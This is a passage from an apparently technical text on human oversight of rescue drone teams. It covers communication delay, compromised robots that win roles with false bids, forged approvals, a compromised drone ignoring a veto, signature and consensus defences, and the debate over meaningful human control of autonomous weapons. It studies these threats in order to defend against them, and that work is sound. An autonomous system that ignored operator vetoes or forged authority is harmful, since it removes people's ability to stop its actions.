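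Staying in touch with the operator leaves the robots less time to explore, but in these simulations the operator's input more than made up for it. The robots fully explored three test environments when operators could send requests and move around. Without that interaction, the same system covered 76% and 81% of the two smaller environments and 33% of the largest. Each figure is an average of five runs. Much of the benefit may come from the operator moving closer to unexplored areas, which shortens the robots' trips back to the operator, rather than from human judgement.

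### What delay does to approvals

A link can be too slow even if it never fails. Southern studied this in *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments* (2010), using OPS-USERS, the simulator from the MIT workload experiments. He replaced the human with a computer model based on earlier participants' reaction times and ran 3,780 ten-minute missions. Each message took between 0 and 10 seconds per hop.

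Southern compared three networks. In the first, the four vehicles and the ground station could all communicate directly. In the second, the vehicles formed two groups, but each vehicle kept a direct link to the ground station. In the third, messages could travel only one way around a ring. The table gives averages over all delays.

| Measure | Fully connected | Two groups | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
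| Area searched | 61.2% | 61.2% | 60.7% |
| Targets found | 54.2% | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| Time that targets were tracked | 92.4% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| Hostile targets destroyed | 28.1% | 27.3% | 19.5% |

Delay affected the destruction of targets most, because the operator had to identify the target, then approve a task list that included the attack, and finally approve the launch. It hardly affected searching, which the vehicles did on their own between tasks. When the delay rose from 0 to 10 seconds per hop, the share of hostile targets destroyed fell by 17 percentage points on average, while the area searched fell by only about 4.

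In the ring, a request and its answer together had to travel all the way around, which took 50 seconds at the longest delay. The simulated operator needed an average of four seconds to confirm a launch, so training people to decide faster would achieve very little on a network that slow. Southern also found no evidence that prompting the operator to review the plan more often made up for poor communication.

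The simulated operator behaved the same way regardless of message delay. Real people may adapt, as participants in the earlier swarm experiment did by giving fewer commands under delay. The simulated operator also approved every launch, so the missions included no late vetoes. Slower approvals only reduced the number of attacks, whereas a late veto would have allowed attacks the operator wanted to prevent.

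The network with two groups did about as well as the fully connected one, although it lacked 8 of the 20 possible one-way links. Southern thinks the direct links between the vehicles and the ground station explain its good tracking results, but he did not test those links separately. If he is right, a team that can keep only some of its links should prioritize those that carry the operator's decisions.

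## What if the messages are forged or a robot is compromised?

A direct link to the operator protects the flood team only if the drones can tell which orders come from the operator. The examples so far have assumed that every message is genuine, even if it arrives late or not at all. But a faulty sensor, a software error or an attacker can produce false messages, and the remedies for lost messages do little against them. Repeating messages, which helps when a bid is lost, also spreads false bids.

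Swarms tolerate robots that simply stop working, because others can take their place. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* points out that this redundancy may not be enough against Byzantine robots, which are faulty or malicious and can disrupt what the others do. Researchers call the remaining robots honest.

### Roles won with false bids

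In CBAA, the auction in which each robot holds one role, a higher bid replaces a lower one on every list it reaches, with no check on whether the bidder can do the job. In an earlier example, drone A misjudged its distance and won the carrier role with a bid of 11, but it still delivered the kit. Suppose A now bids 11 and never sets off. B becomes the relay and C the searcher, and the lists show a conflict-free plan worth 21 points, but the roles actually performed are worth only 10 (6 + 4). If A had crashed before the auction, C would have carried the kit and B would have relayed, for 16 points, so a false bid can hurt the team more than losing the drone would.

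The false claim also lasts, because the safeguard that Lott and Honary use against outdated release messages prevents B and C from clearing A's entry. B and C need a separate rule to clear it, such as a deadline by which the carrier must show progress.

Most of the measurements come from simulated taxi fleets with a central dispatcher, which relies on reported positions much as an auction relies on bids. In *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment*, Francos, Garces and colleagues (2025) simulated four days of San Francisco taxi requests. Some vehicles reported false positions, were assigned passengers and never collected them. A policy that kept reassigning vehicles until pick-up was especially vulnerable to well-informed attackers, because false reports could repeatedly redirect honest vehicles. A policy with fixed assignments avoided this, but a request assigned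 to a faulty vehicle stayed blocked until it expired.

The number of waiting requests did not show the problem. It levelled off while cancellations kept accumulating, because every expired request left the queue. An operator who watches only the list of open deliveries over the flood could miss the same problem, so the screen should also count the deliveries that came too late.

*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such vehicle could destabilise a fleet whose 35 honest vehicles could otherwise meet demand. The researchers then added a monitor that removed suspect vehicles from planning, using both evidence of false positions and evidence of behaviour, such as completed pick-ups and expired requests. The position evidence was often faster but weakened when the false position was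 close to the true one. The behavioural evidence took longer, but used alone it removed no honest vehicles in the comparison. The combined monitor had the lowest costs, although it could not undo earlier cancellations. If a drone carries the only rescue kit, evidence that builds up through failures may come too late.

### Signed approvals and an independent gate

A forged approval or stop order doesn't have to win an auction, because it appears to come from the operator. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a test on a simulated copy of a drone system that didn't authenticate its internal messages. The software accepted a forged mission and sent the nearest drone towards a building. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work that lists missing authentication as a security gap in multi-robot task allocation.

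The usual defence is a digital signature. The ground station computes it from the message and a private key, and each drone checks it with a matching public key that cannot create signatures. If the whole team shared one secret key instead, anyone who captured a drone could issue approvals in the operator's name. A common type of signature would add 64 bytes to a single approval and about 61 kilobytes in total to the 956 messages in the eight-robot auction test described earlier. Robots forward each other's bids, so each bid needs the original bidder's signature. Otherwise, robot B could change robot A's bid before passing it to robot C, and C could not tell.

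A valid signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. It doesn't show that the message is still current, so a drone could accept a genuine approval that someone has recorded and sent again. The signed part should therefore include the drone, the roof, the plan version code, the expiry time and the decision number. Including these details means that the operator may have to approve again when the plan changes, and that the drones need reliable clocks.

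Signatures also don't help much if an attacker controls a drone's software. The drone can still sign false bids with its own key, and it can ignore a genuine veto. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* compares two ways to enforce an automatic veto near buildings, each in at least ten runs with a compromised drone.

| Who enforces the veto | Unsafe commands that reached the flight controller | Result in every run |
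|---|---|---|
| The drone's compromised software | About 18 per run | Hit the building at 4.94 metres a second |
| An independent gate | None | Stopped about 5.9 metres from the building |

The gate acted within about 95 milliseconds of the laser sensor reporting a building less than 10 metres away. But it checked only distance, so it would not stop a drone from dropping its kit on the wrong roof from a safe distance. A gate for the flood team would have to sit between the navigation software and the release mechanism, and check the operator's signed approval itself.

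### Ignoring extreme values

Robots can also cross-check what their team-mates report. In *SwarmRaft* (2025), drones compare their satellite positions with the distances they measure to one another, and a majority of honest drones can override corrupted readings. This could expose a bid based on a false position, but not one based on a false battery level.

Another method limits the effect of false values without finding out who sent them. It is called W-MSR, for weighted mean-subsequence reduced. Each robot discards up to $F$ of the highest values above its own and up to $F$ of the lowest below its own, then averages the rest:

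$$x_i[t+1] = \sum_{j \in R_i[t]} w_{ij}[t]\, x_j[t]$$

Here $x_i[t]$ is robot $i$'s value in round $t$, $R_i[t]$ contains robot $i$ and the neighbours whose values it has kept, and the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1.

Suppose five drones estimate the water depth as 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4 and 9.0 metres, and the last value is false. A plain average gives about 3.5 metres. With $F = 1$, the drone that measured 2.1 discards 2.0 and 9.0, then averages the remaining three values, including its own, to get about 2.2. In a suitable network, the honest robots end up with a common value between their lowest and highest starting values, whatever the others send.

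The method needs many links in the right places. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) defines a network as $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with at least $r$ neighbours outside its group. According to *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012), W-MSR works with up to $F$ faulty neighbours per robot if the network is $(2F+1)$-robust. To meet this condition for one faulty neighbour, a team needs at least five robots, and a team of exactly five needs links between at least nine of its ten possible pairs. In the flood team, A's only neighbour is B, so A would discard B's value whenever it differed from A's own and would learn nothing.

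Having many links doesn't help if they are in the wrong places. *Robustness of Complex Networks* describes two well-connected groups that start with different values, with each robot linked to one neighbour in the other group. Every robot discards that neighbour's value as extreme, so the groups never agree, even though all the robots are honest. Checking a large network for this weakness can take too much computation to be practical. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) therefore recommends looking for arrangements of robots that guarantee enough robustness without a check. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to reach maximum robustness with the fewest links.

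W-MSR suits shared measurements such as water depth or wind. It would be a poor filter for auction bids, because the highest bid wins and W-MSR discards high values. C's genuine bid of 10 is as extreme as a false one. Wang, Hudack and Mou, in *Distributed Algorithm with Resilience for Multi-Agent Task Allocation*, build resistance to malicious agents into an auction in which each agent adds one task at a time.

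### Agreement before an irreversible step

A drop is a yes-or-no decision, so averaging doesn't help. The drones could require team-mates to confirm that the carrier holds a valid approval. But suppose the carrier, C, tells A that it has one and tells B that it doesn't. When B asks A, A reports that C said yes, and B cannot tell whether C gave two different answers or A changed C's answer.

Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that, without signatures, a group can guarantee agreement only if fewer than one third of its members are faulty. Tolerating one faulty drone therefore takes a team of at least four. With signatures, one drone could see that another had signed two contradictory statements, and the one-third limit no longer applies as long as messages arrive within a known time.

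A partition breaks that last condition. The majority rule from an earlier section still works in a partition, but only if the drone that two majorities share is honest. A faulty one can confirm both claims to the same delivery. Let $n$ be the number of drones, $f$ the number of faulty ones and $q$ the number of confirmations that a drop requires. The honest drones must be able to supply enough confirmations by themselves, and any two sets of confirmations must share at least one honest drone:

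$$q \le n-f, \qquad 2q-n \ge f+1$$

Together these conditions require $n \ge 3f+1$. With four drones and one faulty member, each drop needs three confirmations. No threshold works for a team of three. If the carrier needs confirmation from only one team-mate, a faulty team-mate can provide it, and if it needs confirmation from both, a faulty one can block the drop.

The count also assumes that the drones have checked the facts for themselves. *Defending Consensus-Based Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (2026) reports simulations with 300 to 500 drones in which a false view of the situation spread to about 60% of the honest ones. A defence that allowed for this spread remained almost perfectly accurate, while accuracy collapsed under a method that treated each drone's error as fixed and independent. These drones were sensing rather than allocating tasks, but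 a drone that only repeats what the carrier told it likewise adds no independent evidence that a drop happened.

### Shared ledgers that exclude faulty robots

Some swarms record every robot's contributions on a blockchain and use this record to exclude faulty members. Each robot stores the blockchain as a chain of linked blocks, which makes later changes easy to detect. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain, apply the same rules to every robot. *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020) compared this approach with other consensus methods in simulation.

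In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023), Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo then tested it on up to 24 small physical robots. The robots had to estimate what share of a chequered floor was white (the correct answer was 25%). Each robot received digital tokens and had to spend some to submit an estimate. The contract rewarded estimates close to the shared one and rejected outliers, so robots that kept reporting 0% ran out of tokens.

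When nine of the 24 robots were faulty, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, although the robots took longer to agree. Without the filter, the error grew roughly in proportion to the number of faulty robots. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty, the median error stayed below 3 percentage points. After ten hours with 120 robots, the ledger took up only 73.6 megabytes. But in one run, two honest robots that had sent poor estimates early on earned far fewer tokens than the others, so the system could also penalise honest robots for bad luck.

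This filter was designed for a fixed team. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, found that it could fail when robots joined during the mission. If half of the initial robots were faulty, they pulled the shared estimate towards zero, and the filter rejected correct values from the new robots. The researchers replaced the filter with votes. Each robot judges the others by its own criteria and submits a list of robots to remove, and the contract removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists.

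In one simulation, faulty robots kept joining a group of twelve honest ones. When newcomers could vote after one valid estimate, they voted out honest robots, and losing those robots could stall the ledger. When newcomers had to supply ten valid estimates first, the share of faulty robots still rose to as much as 80%, but it fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when no more faulty robots joined. Some honest robots lost their places under both rules. Demonstrations with eight real robots showed a similar pattern.

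None of these ledgers allocated tasks, and they are slow for urgent decisions. Zakir and colleagues set at least 15 seconds between blocks, and gaps were often longer when few robots were in contact. A removal also had to wait five blocks, or at least 75 seconds. A veto that needed its own block could take most of a 20-second window to take effect. The ledger is better suited to deciding which robots may bid for the next delivery than to stopping the current one.

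### How easy should it be to stop the team?

If drones obey every stop order at once, the operator can correct the team's errors quickly, but an attacker can also halt the mission. Stricter checks make this harder for an attacker, but they also delay the operator's real orders. A drone can verify a signature in a small fraction of a second, while confirmation by a second person takes far longer. In the earlier example, a veto sent directly to C took 15 of the 20 available seconds, so if a second operator took another 8 seconds to confirm it, it would arrive 3 seconds late.

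How much proof a stop order needs also depends on what it stops. The trade-off is the same as when a drone decides whether to take over a silent team-mate's task, so the same illustrative values give the same thresholds. C should keep the kit on board if a doubtful stop order has more than a 20% chance of being genuine, whereas a drone photographing a roof should stop only if the chance is above 91%. However, an attacker can lower that chance by sending many false orders, so no fixed threshold solves the problem. The calculation also covers only one action at a time, but an order to land the relay could cut off the other drones, so it needs stronger proof than an order to lock C's release mechanism.

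Automatic stops raise the same difficulty. In another test in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, the safety board could no longer determine whether its sensor data were fresh, so it vetoed every command. The drone stayed on the ground for the whole run, although all its sensors were healthy. The board prevented unsafe flight as intended, but keeping a drone on the ground also prevents it from delivering a kit.

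Zakir and colleagues proposed but did not test several ways for people to share control with a swarm. People could define the conditions for an emergency pause and the kinds of action that need a human co-signature. A compulsory delay before any change to the swarm's rules would give a supervisor time to reject a malicious change. Rule changes are rarely urgent, so they can usually wait. For a drop, co-signatures work better when people must approve the action than when they can only veto it, because a slow second signature then delays the drop instead of letting it go ahead.

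Designers could also make a stop easier to impose than to lift. One signed order from any authorised operator could lock the release mechanism for a minute, while extending the lock or ending it early would need a second operator. An attacker with a stolen key could then delay a delivery but not force one. The attacker could still renew the lock every minute, so each drone should report the orders it obeys and whose key signed them. An operator who sees a stop they didn't send can then withdraw the stolen key and switch to a new one.

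Even perfect signatures cannot stop an attacker from blocking the operator link, since that requires no forged message. If every drop needs the operator's approval, blocking the link halts them all, but if drops proceed unless the operator vetoes them, nobody can prevent them.

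## What makes human control of such a team meaningful?

Designers must decide in advance whether the robots halt every drop or go ahead if the operator link is jammed. The choice depends on what they want human control to achieve. Most writing on that question comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The usual term in that debate is "meaningful human control".

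Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 coined the term "meaningful human control", according to Wood (2026). Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the organisation with putting human control at the centre of the debate. In a briefing for diplomats, Article 36 (2016) starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, does not really control the machine. "Meaningful" marks the threshold between such button-pressing and real control. Article 36 left governments to work out exactly where that threshold lies.

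According to the briefing, control depends on predictable technology that its users understand, accurate information about the aim and the surroundings, human judgement in time to make a difference, and accountability. Control weakens as a machine works over a larger area or for longer, because people move about and commanders change their minds. In UN talks, diplomats now prefer the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Wood regards as continuing the same idea. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the US Department of Defense should adopt meaningful human control.

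The term "meaningful human control" is also used for robot teams outside the military. In *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, Steane, Oakes and colleagues (2023) reviewed 55 articles on people working with drone swarms, whose possible uses include search and rescue. They found very little guidance on how to design such teams and suggested meaningful human control as a foundation. The version they cite requires people to make informed, conscious decisions, know enough about the consequences, and have proper training.

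### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned the idea of meaningful human control into two conditions that engineers can design for. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons.

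The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts were different, the system's behaviour would change to match. Good results alone don't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. It had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

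The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A change of roles over the flood can break both conditions. Suppose an injured person is lying on one side of a flat roof. The operator sees them through C's camera and approves a drop aimed five metres from them. C's kits land within two metres of the aiming point, so the person is safe. C's battery then runs down, and the auction makes A the carrier. A's kits can land up to eight metres off, so one could hit the person, and the operator approved the drop without considering A.

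If the drones' scores leave out landing accuracy, the team fails the tracking condition. The operator said yes because the kit would not hit the person, but A would win the auction whether or not anyone was lying there. The scores usually match what the operator wants, just as snow in a photo usually meant that the animal was a wolf.

The team may also fail the tracing condition, because no one person has all the understanding it requires. The designer knows the role can pass to A, but not that somebody is lying on this roof. The operator knows about the person and expects to answer for the drop, but thinks only C will make it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap in the military, where programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon.

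Their remedy begins before the mission, when operators should check whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers should make that check possible. For the flood team, they could give operators a list of every drone that might take over the drop, with each drone's landing accuracy.

Wood thinks the tracking condition demands too much. He imagines a smart thermostat that cools his office because he is wearing a thick sweater, although a visiting colleague will fall ill in the cold. The thermostat doesn't respond to this moral reason, but Wood says he still controls it and has simply neglected his duty to the colleague. He adds that international law doesn't require weapons to track reasons.

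The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that people can keep a limited machine under control by adapting its surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes. Both sides therefore rely on people who know a machine's limits and use it accordingly. But unlike Wood's thermostat, which remains the same machine after he sets it, the flood team can replace the drone that the operator checked with one that has different limits.

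### Control over a dispersed team

In *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, Verbruggen (2019) argues that an operator has to steer a swarm indirectly, because it exists only as its dispersed members and there is no single entity to command. When robots coordinate by consensus, people also have trouble seeing an agreement form and judging how close the team is to its goal.

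Dispersal also complicates the usual picture of responsibility, in which one person fully controls one machine. Verbruggen warns that people who use many networked machines at once may feel less responsible for the outcome. Others would still hold them accountable, and she asks whether that is fair to someone who struggles to control the system.

Her strongest warnings are about swarms whose behaviour emerges from local rules. The flood team's operator can at least read the auction lists, which show that A has replaced C, but still has to notice the change and know why it matters.

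### One role change under four rules

The debate over what control requires has four main positions. Most participants wrote about weapons, so applying their views to a rescue team extends them beyond their original subject. The table shows what each position implies when A takes over from C.

| What control requires | With a working operator link | With the operator link down |
|---|---|---|
| A person judges each consequential assignment | A asks before it drops the kit | A keeps the kit |
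| A supervisor has a working veto | A announces the drop and allows time for an objection | A keeps the kit, because nobody could stop the drop |
| People set limits in advance | A drops the kit if it is within the limits | The same |
| The team may not reassign certain roles | A becomes the carrier only if a person assigns it | Nobody replaces C |

### A person judges each consequential assignment

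The advocacy group Article 36 wants human judgement over each individual attack. Its definition of control, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), covers when, where and how people use weapons, against what or whom, and with what effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, insists on a human decision close in time to each attack.

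The main argument for this position is that the right decision depends on circumstances nobody can fully know beforehand. The law of war requires people to assess the particular target, the military advantage and the danger to civilians at the time. Article 36 argues that programming this assessment into a machine would abandon a duty the law gives to humans. Over the flood, a new request from A would let the operator move the aiming point or send B instead, even if nobody had foreseen the problem with A's accuracy. This is an advantage over any rule written before launch.

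But the operator may approve A without looking. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* asks whether people in the loop still have any real role. Michael Carey, in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), says that when an operator approves a machine's targets within seconds, the human signature often only makes the machine's judgement look like a person's. If A's kit hit the injured person, the record would show that a human had approved A, even if the operator had two seconds to answer and no figure for A's accuracy.

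Blaming that operator could be unfair and might also fail in court. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An inquiry should therefore ask what the screen displayed, how much time the operator had and how many other requests were waiting. If nobody could have judged the drop properly under those conditions, more of the responsibility lies with the people who designed the screen and staffed the mission. This objection applies to rushed approval, which Article 36's premise about the "fire" button already rules out, and not to giving a person enough time and information to decide.

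Delay is a more serious objection in rescue. A weapon that waits for approval spares its target for the moment, but a rescue drone that waits may let someone die. Let $p$ be the probability that a second look prevents a harmful drop, $H$ the harm, $V$ the value of the delivery, $r$ the share of that value lost per minute and $d$ the delay in minutes. Asking again is worthwhile if

$$p\,H > V\,r\,d.$$

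Suppose the delivery has a value of 10, hitting the person does 40 units of harm, and the delivery loses 2% of its value per minute. If the operator takes half a minute to answer, the delivery loses 0.1, so asking is worthwhile if it prevents a harmful drop more than once in 400 cases. If A needs 30 minutes to regain contact, the delivery loses 6, and asking is worthwhile only if the chance of preventing harm is above 15%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a rule that works well with a good link can be hard to defend without one.

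### A supervisor with a working veto

Supporters of a veto want the team to keep working while a person watches for mistakes. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* says human command must remain able to monitor, intervene, redirect or terminate action at every level. Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, also favours keeping a human on the loop. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) accepts some weapons with a human on the loop under restrictive conditions but calls for a ban on those that leave humans out of the loop.

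The case for a veto is stronger in rescue than in war. Most kit deliveries help someone, so a supervisor who intervenes only when something looks wrong may save more people than one who delays every delivery. The supervisor can also correct mistakes nobody foresaw, if they notice in time.

With A over the roof, a message such as "carrier will drop in 20 seconds" would not be enough. The operator would get the same message if C were carrying the load, and has already decided that this drop is safe. The operator needs to know that A has replaced C and that A's landing error is eight metres instead of two. Without that information, the operator has no reason to stop the drop, even though they can.

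A veto also leaves open who is responsible for a drop that the operator failed to notice. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* suggests that collective responsibility could help close such gaps in responsibility. In the flood case, an inquiry could then consider the designer who left accuracy out of the scores, the manager who gave one person too many drones and the operator who missed the message. That seems fairer than blaming only the last person in the chain. But shared responsibility after an accident doesn't put anyone in a position to stop A. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that some individual is able and motivated to prevent harm.

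### Limits set in advance

If the link is down, humans cannot veto an action, but limits already on board still work. Wood argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon they cannot reach after launch if they have restricted what it can do. He points out that armies already use anti-tank mines and missiles that nobody can redirect after launch. He gives the example of a weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it only at night, when they expect farmers to be at home.

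Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set a weapon's rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He locates meaningful control in the policy loop, where people have time to think. Devitt (2023) similarly considers "advance control directives" that authorise actions in a future situation, in *Meaningful Human Command*. Deveraux (2026) proposes a framework for deciding when, where and how to use autonomous weapons, in a monograph for the US Army War College.

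Carey comes closest to addressing changing roles. He proposes that commanders divide a map into cells, set the highest level of autonomy allowed in each cell, and state when that permission ends. Each machine would also carry a certified rating for what it can do reliably. Near a hospital, only machines with a high rating could choose targets on their own, and the others would need direct human control. When a permission expired, the machine would return to its most restrictive mode. Every boundary would carry the name of the person who set it, so investigators could identify who judged the area safe and whether that judgement was sound. Carey prefers maps because the right settings for a fast-moving swarm may change from block to block, and commanders can't reprogram each machine during the mission.

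A limit of "one kit for this roof before 14:10" would let A make the dangerous drop. If the operator had added a maximum landing error of three metres, A would have to keep the kit, even without a link. Carey's ratings could also prevent the drop if the cell with the injured person required more accuracy than A can provide. For a team that changes its own roles, limits must therefore cover every robot that could take over, including ones the operator hasn't considered. But A can still satisfy every limit and hit the person if nobody thought of landing accuracy before launch.

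The operator must also be able to set the limits. Verbruggen compares two air-defence systems, Aegis and Patriot. Commanders of ships with Aegis write rules for each new mission, while Patriot operators choose from preset modes. Patriot therefore reflects its designers' intentions more than those of the people using it. If the flood operator could choose only between presets such as "urban rescue" and "open water", they could not add a limit for one injured person.

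Limits can also be too wide to give people much control. "Deliver kits anywhere in the district today" restricts the place and time but leaves nearly every decision to the team. Article 36 fears that autonomy will similarly broaden the legal idea of an attack, until one human judgement covers events that people would once have assessed separately. Wood's argument avoids some of this danger because he requires narrow limits on place and time and excludes systems that keep learning during use. His conclusion therefore doesn't justify sending out a team for a whole day with only general instructions.

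### Are robots like soldiers out of contact?

Armies also set limits in advance for people. A commander may state a mission's purpose and limits, then let subordinates choose how to carry it out. If one soldier is hurt, another takes over the task, and nobody concludes that the commander has lost control. Comparing robot teams to soldiers may become more tempting as machines work in larger groups. QOSHE's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026) predicts that they will form platoon- or battalion-sized units that coordinate without human intervention.

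The comparison with human teams supports one part of the case for limits. A commander doesn't have to approve every change of duties personally, so requiring an operator to approve every swap between searcher and relay would hold robot teams to a higher standard than human ones. Robots may even keep to some limits, such as a deadline for drops, more strictly than people do.

But a human subordinate also understands why the order exists. A rescuer who took over from C would see the injured person and move the aiming point, even if nobody had mentioned landing accuracy. A rescuer could also refuse an order that had become dangerous, and would be accountable for that decision. A does none of this unless its designers provided for the situation. Verbruggen reports that experts disagree about whether machines will be able to understand an operator's intentions in the foreseeable future.

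Supporters of advance limits largely accept this difference between robots and soldiers. Wood says that autonomous systems carry out processes and don't make decisions in the full sense, and Carey says that an AI system bears no moral or legal burden. Their argument is therefore stronger if it compares robots to mines or missiles rather than to soldiers. A commander can leave gaps in an order because human subordinates can use judgement to fill them. The operator of a robot team has to write that judgement into the limits or make the decision personally. Delegation is therefore easier to defend for relaying radio messages, where a short list of conditions covers most of what matters, than for making a drop beside an injured person.

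### Roles that a team may not reassign

Some critics conclude that machines should never perform certain functions on their own. *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* argues that fully autonomous weapons cross the threshold of acceptability and that a new treaty should ban them. The objection is partly moral. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the Holy See among those who think it wrong to let a machine control a person's life or death, however advanced the machine is. If that is right, better sensors and tighter limits don't make these weapons acceptable.

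A fixed prohibition is also practical because it doesn't depend on an operator's attention, and nobody can loosen it little by little during a busy mission. In the flood team, designers could lock the carrier role but still let A and B swap the relay and searcher roles. A could then never become the carrier by winning an auction, which would prevent the dangerous drop even if nobody had thought about landing accuracy. The team would keep most of its flexibility, since only one role would be locked.

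A lock can do harm when C fails and nobody can reach the operator, because the person on the roof then gets no kit, although B might have delivered one safely. Wood makes a related objection about weapons, arguing that requiring direct human control over every attack would rule out existing defences against incoming missiles, some of which operate without a person in or on the loop. A prohibition is therefore easiest to justify for functions meant to harm people, and hardest where inaction is likely to kill. For aid deliveries, a lock makes sense if the operator link is reliable or a failed drop could do great harm. Otherwise, setting conditions on which robot may take over would probably save more people.

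### Does an approval cover whichever robot acts?

Article 36's account of an attack suggests that one approval can cover several robots. Its 2016 briefing acknowledges that, in the law of war, an attack may include several strikes on several objects. The briefing doesn't require separate control over every warhead, although Wood objects that control over individual attacks could mean this. It requires a human to judge a specific objective in the circumstances at the time, and to make a new judgement before a machine moves on to another attack. By analogy, a drop on a different roof needs a new approval, but a change of drone over the same roof may not.

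But the same delivery can have different effects when another drone makes it. The tracking condition suggests a better test, which is whether the operator would still have approved the drop if they had known A would make it. If they approved only because the person needed a kit, the approval can pass to any drone able to deliver one. If they approved because C could place the kit safely, the approval can't pass to A.

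The software cannot read the operator's reasons, so the approval has to state them as conditions. For example, it could allow any drone with a landing error below three metres to deliver one kit to this person on this roof before 14:10. If B's error is 2.5 metres, B may take over without a new approval, while A needs one. An approval tied to C alone would be simpler and would catch more unexpected problems, but it would delay B needlessly.

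Conditions on an approval can cover only the reasons that the operator can put into words. The operator may have approved drone C's drop because its live picture showed the roof holding and the person lying still. A landing-accuracy figure cannot replace that picture, so the approval should end when C leaves. For the same reason, it would be unfair to hold the operator responsible for drone B's drop merely because B met the conditions. The operator should have been able to see which drones met the conditions, and what each might do differently, before approving the drop.

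## What do laws and fielded systems require of the human?

The operator who approved C's drop could insist that any replacement land its kit within three metres, but almost no law requires the team's designers to offer that choice. Most rules cover either the final act, such as using force or dropping an object, or the design and staffing of the system before deployment. Far fewer cover the moment in between, when A takes over from C. The rules also depend on whether the robots carry weapons, whether they fly, and who operates them.

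### The US weapons directive

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a military drone team that only delivered rescue kits.

The directive requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a human to approve every attack. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a human-in-the-loop rule that US policy does not contain.

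The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects its own. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning an operator can end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. The 2023 version dropped the word "human" before "operator", but it still defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) notes.

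None of these categories depends on which robot acts. Once an operator has selected a particular target, the robots can freely reassign the task among themselves and the team still counts as semi-autonomous. In the flood example, approval for one person on one roof would likewise pass from C to A, regardless of how accurately A lands.

A second requirement could stop A. Weapons must complete their engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of commanders and operators. If they cannot, they must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. This requirement would protect the person on the roof only if someone had already made landing accuracy one of the constraints.

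The directive requires the screen to show trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform, and to give them "transparent feedback on system status". A designer could reasonably read this as including a change of carrier, but the directive does not mention changes of role.

The testing rules come closer to covering role reassignment. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, and any new "operating state" added after the first operational tests may need its own tests. An operating state is a set of values describing the system's status, which could include which robot holds which role. Three robots can fill three roles in six ways, but ten robots can fill ten roles in about 3.6 million ways. Nobody can test each of those in the field, so testers have to rely on simulation and on proofs about the allocation rules.

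Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. The officials approve a design and its intended use, so the approved software can change roles during a mission without a new review, though a substantially different allocation algorithm might need one.

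### When the weapon loses its operator

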